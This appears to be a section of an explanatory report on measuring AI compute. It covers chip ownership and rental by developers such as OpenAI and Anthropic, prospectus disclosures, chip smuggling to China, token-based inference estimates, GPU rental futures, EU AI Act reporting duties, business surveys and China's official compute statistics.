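About a quarter of all Nvidia compute has no named owner in the dataset. Much of it probably belongs to neoclouds, the dozens of smaller cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", a marketing term for projects that a government supports but a company usually owns. Neoclouds and sovereign AI projects overlap to an unknown extent, so adding them together would count some chips twice. Analysts with paid access to industry research may know more, and Epoch AI warns that its public work does not replace such research.

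### From owners to users

OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their compute in 2025, while Google's, Meta's and SpaceX's AI laboratories mostly used chips that their parent companies owned. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much compute each of these developers had available for research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
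|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Partly guessed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Partly guessed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | SpaceX's chip counts |

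The estimate for OpenAI is one of the better ones because two methods give similar results. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of capacity for the end of 2025, and the researchers converted it using the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion, gave 1.64 million. The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when power gives 384,000 and spending gives 506,000.

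The dataset counts available chips and does not measure how much they are used. It also treats similar activities differently. When a customer uses one of Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic pays for the computing, so the chips count as Anthropic's. Before 2026, Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own customers without charging OpenAI for the computing, and those chips mostly do not count as OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that the choice of how to count these chips could change either developer's total by 10–25%.

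Anthropic shows how the two datasets fit together. In the owners dataset it has no chips at the end of 2025, because it rented from Amazon and Google. The users dataset gives it 1.19 million H100-equivalents, which the researchers calculated as follows:

1. They took Anthropic's power capacity from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that its rival had about 1.4 GW. They treated this as a rough guide, with a range of 1.0–1.9 GW and a median of 1,377 MW.
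2. They estimated that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used 52% of that power, based largely on the size of the Amazon campus in Indiana.
3. They assumed about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt for Trainium2 and 977 for the Nvidia chips and TPUs. After small adjustments, the weighted average is 865.
4. They multiplied 1,377 MW by 865 to get about 1.19 million.

OpenAI had a motive to make its rival look small, and outsiders can't tell how it arrived at 1.4 GW. The memo puts Anthropic's power at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. If compute were proportional to spending, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, below the published range. Anthropic used cheaper chips and may have added much of its capacity late in the year, which could explain the gap. Chips at known sites support the higher figure. Epoch AI's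 estimate for the Indiana campus alone is 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

Adding Anthropic's 1.19 million chips to those of Amazon and Google would make the total 1.19 million too high, because the same chips would appear once under their owner and once under their user. An analyst can avoid this double counting by adding up only owners or only users. In the users dataset, the researchers also have to make sure that the total for a parent company's own laboratory excludes the chips the parent rents out.

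For Google, that subtraction requires a lot of guesswork. The researchers estimated that Google had 3.42 million H100-equivalents in operation. Google's finance chief had said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. The researchers guessed that DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half, mainly to serve its Gemini models to businesses, and 57% of the other half. That gives DeepMind 46% of Google's total, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. But the range for DeepMind's share of the cloud half is 20–61%. If the true figure is 20%, DeepMind's total includes about 260,000 H100-equivalents that outside customers used, and any of those that Anthropic rented are also counted in Anthropic's total.

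These rules need regular revision. Broadcom reported that Anthropic had placed orders to buy $21 billion worth of TPUs directly, and Broadcom's chief executive spoke of 1 GW of capacity in 2026. That would be about 600,000 of the newest chips, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents. An analyst who added Anthropic's purchases but still assigned every TPU to Google would count these chips twice.

### What stock-market listings have revealed

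A company that wants to sell shares to the public must tell investors about risks such as dependence on a few customers. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, named Microsoft in its March 2025 prospectus as the source of 62% of its 2024 revenue. Its later accounts refer only to "Customer A", which provided 72% of revenue in 2025 and 45% in the first quarter of 2026. Outsiders can be fairly sure from the prospectus that Customer A is Microsoft.

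CoreWeave also disclosed how many chips it had, which cloud providers rarely do. It ended 2023 with 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW of capacity, and 2024 with 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW. The capacity added in 2024 works out at 1.47 kW per added chip, close to the 1.39 kW per H100 at Colossus 1, so the prospectus supports the conversion from power to chips that researchers use for other companies. In its quarterly results for 2025, CoreWeave gave its power capacity but stopped reporting the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that it owned about 520,000 by the end of that year, including some awaiting installation. At assumed rental prices and 80% occupancy, the installed chips would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

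The 10% threshold can also provide information about customers that fall below it. Meta signed a contract with CoreWeave worth $14.2 billion until the end of 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, only two customers exceeded 10% of CoreWeave's $2 billion in revenue, and they were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta therefore paid at most $200 million that quarter, about a third of the contract's average rate. Adding up the contracts in press announcements would have greatly overstated the compute Meta was renting at the time.

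SpaceX's filing gave the number of chips at Colossus 2 but is less clear about rented compute. SpaceX disclosed that "infrastructure and cloud computing" costs in its AI business rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025, but these costs include equipment it owns. From this and other items, the researchers inferred that SpaceX spent $1–2 billion a year on renting compute. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent 57,000–114,000 H100s year-round.

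Contracts also show how quickly Anthropic's computing costs have grown. The company reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. In May 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice its total cloud spending in 2025. The payment is not enough to work out how many chips Anthropic is renting, because the parties have not specified how much of Colossus 2 the deal includes.

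The established cloud companies have not needed to publish a new prospectus since the AI boom began, and their accounts still combine AI with other business. They report total investment but do not separate AI chips from ordinary servers and buildings, and Amazon's figure includes warehouses. In early 2025 Meta told investors that most of that year's investment would go to its "core business", which includes using AI to choose posts and advertisements. This statement does not usefully limit generative AI's share of the AI investment. If all the investment was for AI, the core business took more than half of it. But if only 70% was for AI and the core business took 51% of the total, including everything unrelated to AI, then the core business's AI systems took 21 of the 70 percentage points, or 30% of the AI investment.

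Google's half-and-half split has a similar weakness because Google did not specify whether it was dividing electricity, money or computing power. SemiAnalysis separately estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of Google's compute. If both figures are right and use the same unit, only 10% is left for search, advertising, maps and the consumer version of Gemini. At least one of them is probably wrong or measures something else.

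### Resale and smuggling

Companies that rent compute can rent it out again. Nvidia's cloud service reportedly runs on machines rented from Oracle and neoclouds. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, and in 2026 it agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX. If Google rented out some of those GPUs, the same chip-hour would produce revenue for both SpaceX and Google. Adding up cloud companies' revenue would then overstate compute in use. An accurate count has to follow each chip to its last customer, and only the companies' billing records could show who that is.

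Smuggling causes some chips to be counted under the wrong owner and country, though it does not change the number that Nvidia has sold. A server maker or small cloud company in Asia buys the chips legally, and some of them then go to China in breach of American export controls. American prosecutors have accused several Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth at least $500 million, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered.

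Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. Its central estimate of the Nvidia compute that Chinese customers have bought legally since 2022 is 400,000 H100-equivalents. China may therefore have acquired anywhere from somewhat less to several times more Nvidia compute through smuggling than through legal sales. The researchers show smuggled chips as a separate category and assume that none came from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. If all the smuggled chips came from the quarter of Nvidia compute that has no named owner, they would make up between a tenth and half of that quarter.

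Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in other countries, a practice American rules still allowed in early 2026. Those chips never enter China, so neither customs records nor ownership data show who uses them. Several proposed laws would require cloud providers to identify such customers.

### The reasons for secrecy

Companies rarely justify this secrecy in detail, but there are several plausible reasons for it. These reasons apply much more strongly to a single company's current figure than to an industry-wide total that is six months or a year old.

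One reason companies keep chip purchases private is to protect their bargaining position. A developer that urgently needs 100,000 chips will get a worse price if Nvidia and the cloud providers know it has no alternative, and Nvidia would rather small customers not see the discounts that large ones receive. This is a good reason to keep current orders and prices private, but a weak reason to hide past quantities. Nvidia already knows how many chips it sold to each direct customer, and an old industry total would not reveal any company's discount or deadline.

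Disclosure may also reveal a company's plans to rivals, who can guess from a sudden doubling of compute that a developer is preparing a larger model. But OpenAI's memo about Anthropic shows that competitors make such estimates anyway, and with better information than the public has. Compute figures also become outdated quickly while the world's stock of compute grows about 2.6-fold a year. OpenAI published its own capacity for three successive year-ends, presumably because large figures impress investors. A company that has fallen behind or would rather look small might suffer more from disclosure, so OpenAI's example does not prove that named figures are harmless, but it does make it hard to argue that publishing an old total would do serious damage.

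Confidentiality clauses in customer contracts are more binding, since a cloud provider that published a client's usage could face a lawsuit. These clauses normally allow disclosures that the law requires, and CoreWeave named Microsoft in its prospectus. Totals can also reveal a customer's usage if they cover too few companies. Microsoft provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, so CoreWeave's total rented capacity would have been close to the amount Microsoft rented. A safe total would have to combine many providers, with no single customer making up most of it.

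Site security is different because the risk does not fade with time. A data centre stays in the same place for decades, so a year-old plan of its power supply is as useful to a saboteur as a new one. Delaying publication therefore does little to protect sites, but combining them into a national total in megawatts helps because the total does not reveal their locations. Satellites can already photograph the largest sites. Security is also no reason to withhold how much compute a developer rents, provided the figure does not identify the building.

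Companies can also cite competition law as a reason not to share figures. Rivals that exchange current figures on their capacity, prices or customers can use them to avoid competing, and the authorities may treat the exchange as collusion. This is an obstacle to a voluntary scheme in which cloud providers send their figures to each other, but much less of one to reporting to a statistics office that publishes only old totals, as long as the office protects the individual figures and includes enough companies. If only two companies contributed, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's.

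## Measuring demand from disclosures, token counts and rental prices

Billing records omit demand from customers whom a cloud provider has turned away, so they cannot show how fast demand is growing or how large the shortage is. Suppose a provider has 100,000 chips and rents them all out, but customers want 120,000 at the current price. A year later, it has 150,000 chips and again rents them all out, but customers want 200,000. The billing records show use growing by 50%, while demand has grown by 67% and the shortage has risen from 20,000 chips to 50,000.

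Providers can ration scarce compute by putting customers on waiting lists, limiting requests or offering a smaller model, and these methods leave little trace. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that in October 2026 Google removed the two larger Gemini models from free accounts, leaving only the smallest. Google gave no reason, and it may have wanted to sell subscriptions rather than save compute. Either way, someone who would have used a larger model now appears in the records as a user of the smallest one. Logs of refused requests are a poor measure of unmet demand, because software often resends a refused request several times and customers who have given up send none.

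Recorded use can also exceed real need. Customers may keep idle chips reserved for fear that a shortage will keep them from getting the chips back. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Alibaba's production systems which found that high demand for GPUs did not mean high effective utilisation. Some GPUs could not be used because the CPUs beside them were overloaded or because the GPUs themselves were in the wrong places on the network.

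Order backlogs at least give some indication of future demand. In July 2026, Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) put its cloud backlog, the money customers have committed to pay in later years, at $514 billion. This covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI. If customers spent all of it renting H100s at $2 an hour over five years, it would pay for 5.9 million chips running continuously. If only half were for AI and the contracts ran for ten years, that half would pay for 1.5 million.

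Backlogs may also count the same need more than once. A developer that needs 50,000 chips may reserve them from two providers in case one is late. If one of those providers then rents the chips from a smaller cloud company, three companies will each have an order for 50,000 chips. When the shortage ends, customers cancel the duplicate orders, so a backlog can shrink even though nobody is using less compute.

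### What developers disclose about training

Outsiders can often calculate the compute that went into training a single model. For each token of training data, a typical language model performs about two operations per parameter (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out the adjustments. Therefore:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

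Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier could do that in under two days at 40% of its peak speed. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula includes only the parameters used.

The calculation is easiest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers of closed models usually publish neither number. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked how much of this information was available for 62 selected AI systems in August 2026.

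| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the audit | 27 | 35 |
| With an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

None of the closed models released in 2026 had a training compute estimate. A METR time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Forecasters would like to relate this measure of ability to training compute, but can do so for only seven of the 62 systems. A trend fitted to the models with known compute would mostly describe open and older models, and might not hold for the most capable ones.

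The contrast between 8 of 27 and 35 of 35 is probably exaggerated. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records the analysis needed, so an open-weight model without a compute estimate was less likely to be included. The compute figures also come mainly from Epoch AI's database and a series derived from it, so a blank means that those researchers had no estimate. The developer may have been secretive, or nobody may have studied a new model yet. But selection cannot easily explain why all the closed models from 2026 lack estimates.

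Hardware disclosure is patchy even among open models. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Software searched each model's description page and any linked research paper or code for signs of the chips used in training. The researchers treated strong evidence, such as a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as conclusive, and used a language model to decide when the evidence was weaker.

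The software found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of the 3,876 models in the final count, and no sign of any chip for more than 40%. That 40% reflects both developers' secrecy and the limits of the search, which left out some chipmakers, such as Cerebras. The software could also wrongly suggest that a model was trained on Nvidia chips, because code that mentions CUDA may be there only to help others run the model. Epoch AI lists training hardware for 38% of the closed models in its database of notable models. Ríos and colleagues point out that the share whose developers reported it themselves must be lower.

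Knowing that a developer used H100s is of little use for measuring compute without the number of chips, the hours they ran and their utilisation. Ríos and colleagues recommend that developers document both the training and inference hardware for every model, mainly because the same model can behave differently on different chips. Their proposal would therefore not necessarily lead developers to disclose chip counts, hours or utilisation.

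### What the EU AI Act requires

In 2024, many leading developers stopped disclosing how much compute they used in the main phase of training, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to record this figure for regulators if they offer general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, in the EU.

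| Duty | Who receives the information | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including training compute, training time and energy consumption | The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or when the developer knows that it will | The Commission | The Commission must publish a list of models with "systemic risk", but not their compute |
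| Summarise the content used for training | Everyone | Yes, but it describes data and not compute |

These duties began in August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model counts as a systemic risk. Officials must protect any trade secrets they receive.

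The published list will reveal little about quantities of compute. A model is normally listed because its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Commission can also add a smaller one for other reasons. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be listed in the same way as one trained with a hundred times as much. The cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the threshold in about three days.

Unlike the public, the AI Office can ask for the figure for every covered model. It could publish a total, though the Act does not require it to. That total would still leave out most demand for compute, because the documentation covers the training of particular models. It omits the compute that developers use to answer requests and much of what they use for research that never leads to a released model.

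### From tokens to chips

Token counts fill part of this gap because they measure inference. Google's chief executive reported in May 2026 that the company was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that (Pichai 2026, *I/O 2026*).

Google reports the traffic through its model APIs more often. Outside developers use these APIs to build Google's models into their own software. The monthly amounts in the table assume that the rate per minute stayed constant for 30 days.

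| Quarter | Tokens per minute | Tokens per month |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion | 0.30 quadrillion |
| Q4 2025 | over 10 billion | over 0.43 quadrillion |
| Q1 2026 | 16 billion | 0.69 quadrillion |
| Q2 2026 | 22 billion | 0.95 quadrillion |
| Q3 2026 | nearly 32 billion | nearly 1.4 quadrillion |

The rates come from Rijo's summary of Google's quarterly reports. In May 2026 the API processed 19 billion tokens a minute, which amounts to about a quarter of Google's monthly total. The rest came from products such as Search and the Gemini app, and from Google's own staff. Google's internal developer tools were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day, six times as many as in March.

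To estimate the compute behind these tokens, one can start from the number of operations:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The factor is two, for one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Training has a factor of six because it also involves working out how to adjust the parameters. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. Many large models are divided into sections called experts and send each token through only a few of them, so a model with a trillion parameters may have fewer than 100 billion active ones.

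Take a quadrillion tokens (10¹⁵) a month on a model with 100 billion active parameters:

1. The work is 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10²⁶ operations.
2. A 30-day month has 2.59 million seconds, so the chips must perform about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second on average.
3. An H100 at 30% of its 16-bit peak performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.
4. Dividing the second result by the third gives about 260,000 H100s.

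The 30% is an average over the whole month, including hours when the chips are idle. Each of the assumptions can change the answer by a factor of several.

| Assumptions for a quadrillion tokens a month | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 100 billion active parameters, 30% utilisation, no caching | 260,000 |
| Same, but 10 billion active parameters | 26,000 |
| Same, but 300 billion active parameters | 780,000 |
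| Same, but 10% utilisation | 780,000 |
| Same, but 50% utilisation | 156,000 |
| Same, but 80% of tokens come from a cache | 52,000 |
| 10 billion active parameters, 50% utilisation, 80% cached | 3,100 |
| 300 billion active parameters, 10% utilisation, no caching | 2.3 million |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 750. Google does not publish the number of active parameters in its main models, and its token total covers many models of different sizes. The short summaries in its search results may come from a much smaller model than the one a programmer pays for, but the total counts tokens from both equally.

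Caching stores a model's intermediate results for text it has already read, so that it does not have to process the same text again. This matters most for agents, which send the whole history of a task back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 1,000 more. Over 20 steps, the inputs add up to 390,000 tokens, but only 29,000 of them are new. Converting all 390,000 into operations would overstate the work 13-fold. Pichai did not specify whether cached tokens count towards Google's total.

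Cached tokens still require some work, because the chip has to fetch the stored results from memory. The formula also leaves out the operations that compare each token with earlier ones. These operations are a small part of the work for short texts but can be a large part for very long ones, so the formula may underestimate the work for long texts.

Chip utilisation depends on the mix of input and output tokens. A model can process thousands of input tokens at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. It generates its answer one token at a time, and the circuits are idle for much of that time while data arrives from memory. Providers can raise utilisation by processing many customers' requests together, but this works less well when traffic is light or customers want fast replies. Two companies with the same model and the same token count may therefore need quite different numbers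 of chips.

The extreme assumptions give a range of 10,000 to 7.5 million H100s for Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.42 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. The top of the range is therefore implausible, since Google would have had to more than double its compute in five months and use all of it for inference. Combining the two sources narrows the range but does not produce a good estimate.

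Token counts are a little better for tracking growth, but only if the models and the counting method stay the same, which they rarely do. Google's API tokens grew about 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the 8-bit computing power of all the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to the middle of 2026. Google may have given its API a larger share of its chips, but it could also have served more of the traffic with smaller models, cached more of it or used its chips more efficiently. Like billing records, token counts also exclude the requests that Google turned away.

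### Rental prices and compute futures

Rental prices can respond to unmet demand, which usage records omit, but for years few people could see what others were paying. 财联社's *AI算力开启金融化时代* (2026) quotes Carmen Li, chief executive of the price-data firm Silicon Data, as saying that two companies could pay very different prices for identical GPU time with no way to tell which had the better deal. Li has a commercial interest in this problem, but it is well known in the industry that prices vary widely by provider and contract length.

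Silicon Data publishes a daily index of the hourly rent for several AI chips, including the H100, the B200 and AMD's MI300X. According to 杨 in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, Silicon Data collects prices from cloud providers, data centres that host other companies' machines and private rentals, and converts them into a standard hourly price.

The conversion is hard because the rent for an H100 depends on the length of the contract, the network between the chips and whether the provider may take the chip back at short notice. Suppose an H100 costs $3 an hour on demand and $2 with a one-year contract. If 80% of the prices in the sample are on-demand prices, the simple average is $2.80. If their share falls to 50%, the average drops 11% to $2.50, even though no price has changed. The compiler of an index can avoid this by fixing the weights, but to match them to the market, it needs to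 know how many chips customers rent on each kind of contract, which cloud providers keep secret.

Several exchanges now want to build financial products on GPU rental price indices, and *The GPU compute index race begins* (Wong and Graham, 2026) describes how these exchanges have been teaming up with competing index providers. In May 2026 CME Group, which runs the large futures exchanges in Chicago and New York, announced compute futures with Silicon Data. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reported that CME later planned to start trading on that date, with one contract for the H100 and one for the B200. In September the exchange Nodal announced a rival plan based on an index from Compute Desk. The American regulator, the CFTC, slowed CME down, and *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that the contracts would not have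 approval by early October.

Each CME contract covers 730 GPU-hours, the average number of hours in a month, as Li and colleagues note. Suppose a developer expects to rent 1,000 H100s for a month next spring and buys 1,000 contracts at $2.50 an hour. If the index has risen to $3 by then, the developer receives 1,000 × 730 × $0.50 = $365,000, which offsets the higher rent. If the index has fallen to $2, the developer pays $365,000 but saves the same amount on rent. The number of contracts held would be a poor measure of compute, because the contracts settle in cash and investors who never rent a chip can trade them.

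A price can show that compute has become scarcer, but the number of chips in use may have gone up or down. If the H100's rent rises by 10%, developers may have started a rush for chips and rented more than ever, or a power failure may have taken some out of service. To turn the price rise into a quantity, an economist needs to know how strongly buyers and sellers react to prices. For small changes:

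shortage at the old price ≈ price rise × (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

Demand elasticity is the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises by 1%, and supply elasticity is the percentage by which providers add chips in response to the same rise. Providers can add very few chips in the short run, so supply elasticity is close to zero. If demand elasticity is 0.5, a 10% price rise means that, at the old price, customers would have wanted 5% more chips than were available. If it is 2, they would have wanted 20% more. Estimating demand elasticity requires data on quantities, so prices cannot replace that data.

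Rental indices also cover only part of the market. They exclude the TPUs Google uses to train its own models, because Google pays no rent for them, and they miss five-year contracts that developers signed at private prices. H100 rents tend to fall as faster chips arrive, so they can drop even while AI compute in general is scarce. If a provider keeps its list price fixed and makes customers wait, the index will not show the shortage.

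Futures prices would add information about what traders expect. Silicon Data already publishes forward prices up to 36 months ahead. Traders can store oil and sell it later, which ties its current price to its future price. GPU rental prices lack this link because an unused GPU-hour is lost, as 杨 points out. If futures for next year cost more than renting now, nobody can profit by stockpiling hours, so the price gap depends mainly on expectations of future demand and supply.

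CME first announced a plan to use a standard unit, one H100 working at 16 bits for an hour, with fixed conversion rates for other chips. The later contracts have a separate index for each chip, which avoids the conversion. Li and colleagues, who work for a Shanghai company that promotes its own unit, compared values adjusted for actual performance with values calculated from specifications. The two differed by 74% for AMD's MI300X and by about 31% for Huawei's Ascend 910B, which suggests that conversion rates can depend heavily on the method. The adjusted values come from a few servers and outsiders cannot reproduce them from the published specifications, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

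### What business surveys ask

Statistical offices have long asked firms about their use of technology, and unlike researchers, they can require many firms to answer. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey of firms with at least ten employees. Firms report whether they use any of several kinds of AI, such as speech recognition, text generation and image recognition, and for what purposes. They also report which cloud services they buy, from e-mail and file storage to computing power for their own software. In the United States, the Census Bureau began asking businesses in 2023 whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services.

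These surveys work well for showing how widely firms have adopted AI and which industries are behind. But like the OECD's 2022 questionnaire, they don't record amounts of compute. A bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot and a bank that trains models on 5,000 rented GPUs both answer that they use AI. If 20% of firms in one country use AI and 30% do in another, the first country may still use far more compute.

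The share of firms using AI can also miss growth in compute. It cannot exceed 100%, and it stops rising once most firms have tried a chatbot, but the compute behind each firm can keep multiplying as staff move from short questions to agents that work for hours. The cloud question about computing power is a closer measure of compute, but a firm can truthfully answer yes if it uses a single ordinary server.

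Adding a question on quantity would help only with some firms. A company that rents GPUs could report the chip-hours on its bill, but one that buys tokens or a monthly subscription could report only what it spent. Sampling is also difficult because a few firms use most of the compute. Suppose 10,000 firms rent 10 chips each and one firm rents 400,000. A random sample of 500 will almost certainly miss the large firm, giving an estimate of 100,000 chips when the true total is 500,000. If the sample includes the large firm with the same weight as the others, the estimate will be about 8 million. A survey of compute would therefore have to include every large user and sample only the rest, or collect the figures from cloud providers.

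### Classifying developers' compute by purpose

Neither surveys nor API token counts cover what AI developers do with compute inside their own companies. Chan and colleagues propose measuring it as part of a set of 14 indicators of how far AI is automating AI research. They would have each leading developer divide its compute, in FLOP, among the following purposes:

- the main phase of training and the later phases that refine the model
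- tests of finished models
- research experiments
- internal inference, such as coding agents that work for the company's own staff
- inference for customers

They are most interested in internal inference. If it grows much faster than inference for customers, AI systems are probably doing more of the company's research. If both rise, the company could simply be growing. Token use in Google's developer tools rose from half a trillion to 3 trillion a day. This is the kind of change they want to track, but Google published the figures as a sign of success and has no obligation to continue the series.

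Chan and colleagues consider the measurement fairly feasible because developers already track compute to control costs and plan large training runs. Developers lack a consistent way to label that compute, so Chan and colleagues suggest one program that labels each job when a researcher submits it to the cluster and another that sorts records of internal chats and agents by topic.

Some work will be hard to label as training or inference. To refine a model, developers often let it attempt thousands of problems and then reward the successful attempts. The chips are running inference during these attempts, but the purpose is training. If one company counts the attempts as inference and another counts them as training, their figures cannot be compared, and a change in how one company counts them could look like a change in its research. Measuring in FLOP is also difficult. Nvidia's engineers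 had no record of training utilisation for most of the chip-hours they reviewed in their own clusters, so chip-hours for each purpose would probably be easier to collect, even if they are less precise.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals, because the breakdown would reveal a company's resources and research priorities to its rivals. They also warn that companies might understate how much they have automated to avoid regulation, and that outsiders would struggle to check the reports. Metered electricity or cloud bills could confirm the total, but not whether the developer had categorized the work correctly.

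The same systems could also provide some evidence of unmet demand. The software that assigns jobs to a cluster usually keeps a queue of jobs waiting for chips, and records how many chips each job requested and how long it waited. Researchers may request more than they need when they expect a long wait, so the queue would overstate demand during a shortage, but it would still be one of the few records of compute that people asked for and did not get.

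## China's official compute statistics

Unlike most governments, China's publishes a national total for AI compute. At the end of September 2026 the country had 2,592 EFLOPS of "intelligent compute", 146% more than a year earlier, according to an official of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT, or 工业和信息化部) cited in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026). One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Intelligent compute means GPUs and other processors for AI, not ordinary servers and supercomputers. The ministry did not state the numerical precision of the calculations, so outsiders have to guess it to convert the total into a number of chips.

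### Who reports and who checks

The ministry orders a census of data centres, and local authorities pass the order on to operators. In January 2024 Shanghai's economy and information technology commission, 上海市经济信息化委 (2024), asked for details of every centre, including those planned or under construction, with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each. That threshold of 250 kilowatts is enough for about 180 H100s and their servers. Researchers using satellite images can miss sites several hundred times larger. Operators had eight days to send in a spreadsheet and a stamped paper copy. For the next round, 上海市经济信息化委 (2025) told them to enter each centre in an online register, the China Computing Platform.

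Li and colleagues, researchers at a Shanghai company who promote their own unit of compute, describe a stricter system. In their account, operators report every quarter and express the capacity of all their processors as theoretical peak speed at 32-bit precision. Inspectors visit a random sample of at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial authorities check electricity and traffic meters.

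The official texts confirm little of this. Li and colleagues cite MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), but the plan does not mention quarterly reports, a 32-bit rule or inspections of a tenth of machine rooms. Their other reference is a technical standard whose full text they had not yet compared with their own method. Shanghai's notices describe an annual census. The ministry announces end-of-quarter totals, which would fit quarterly reporting, but it could also be updating the census with estimates.

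The inspections that official documents describe cover energy use. Under the ministry's inspection manual, 工业和信息化部's *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), operators check their own energy efficiency before officials review the result. In Shanghai, 上海市经济信息化委 (2026) applies energy inspections to facilities with more than 800 standard racks, or 2 megawatts. An inspector who reads the electricity meter might notice a centre that claims far more chips than it could power, but the reading would not reveal a smaller exaggeration or a rating at the wrong precision.

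Some cities are replacing forms with automatic reports. Under Xiamen's technical specification, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (Geyl, 2025), computers send indicators to the city's platform every day. Shanghai's data bureau and communications regulator (上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局, 2026) require suppliers that join the city's platform to report the type and amount of their compute, but joining is voluntary. Daily reports are more up to date than a yearly form, but they are no more accurate if the operator still supplies the chip's rating.

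### Totals and targets

The table gives the main official figures. The total for September 2025 follows from the growth rate that the ministry announced a year later.

| Figure | EFLOPS | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| National target for 2025, all compute | 300, about 105 of it intelligent | Not stated, apparently 32 bits |
| Shenzhen's targets for 2025 | 14 general, 25 intelligent, 2 supercomputing | 32, 16 and 64 bits |
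| Intelligent compute, June 2025 | 788 | Not stated |
| Intelligent compute, September 2025 | about 1,054 | Not stated |
| Intelligent compute, 2025 | 1,590 | Not stated |
| Intelligent compute, March 2026 | 1,882 | Not stated |
| Intelligent compute, September 2026 | 2,592 | Not stated |
| National target for 2030, intelligent compute | 9,800 | Not stated |

环球网's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) gives the June 2025 figure, and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the March 2026 figure. The industry's five-year plan, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), gives the 2025 total and the 2030 target. Reaching the target requires growth of about 44% a year from 2025, much slower than the 146% the ministry has just reported.

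The 2023 plan appears to measure compute at 32-bit precision. Its glossary equates one EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. Each has a peak of about 0.1 EFLOPS at 64 bits and roughly twice that at 32 bits, so the comparison works only at 32 bits. A glossary from Beijing's city government, *名词解释*, makes the same comparison.

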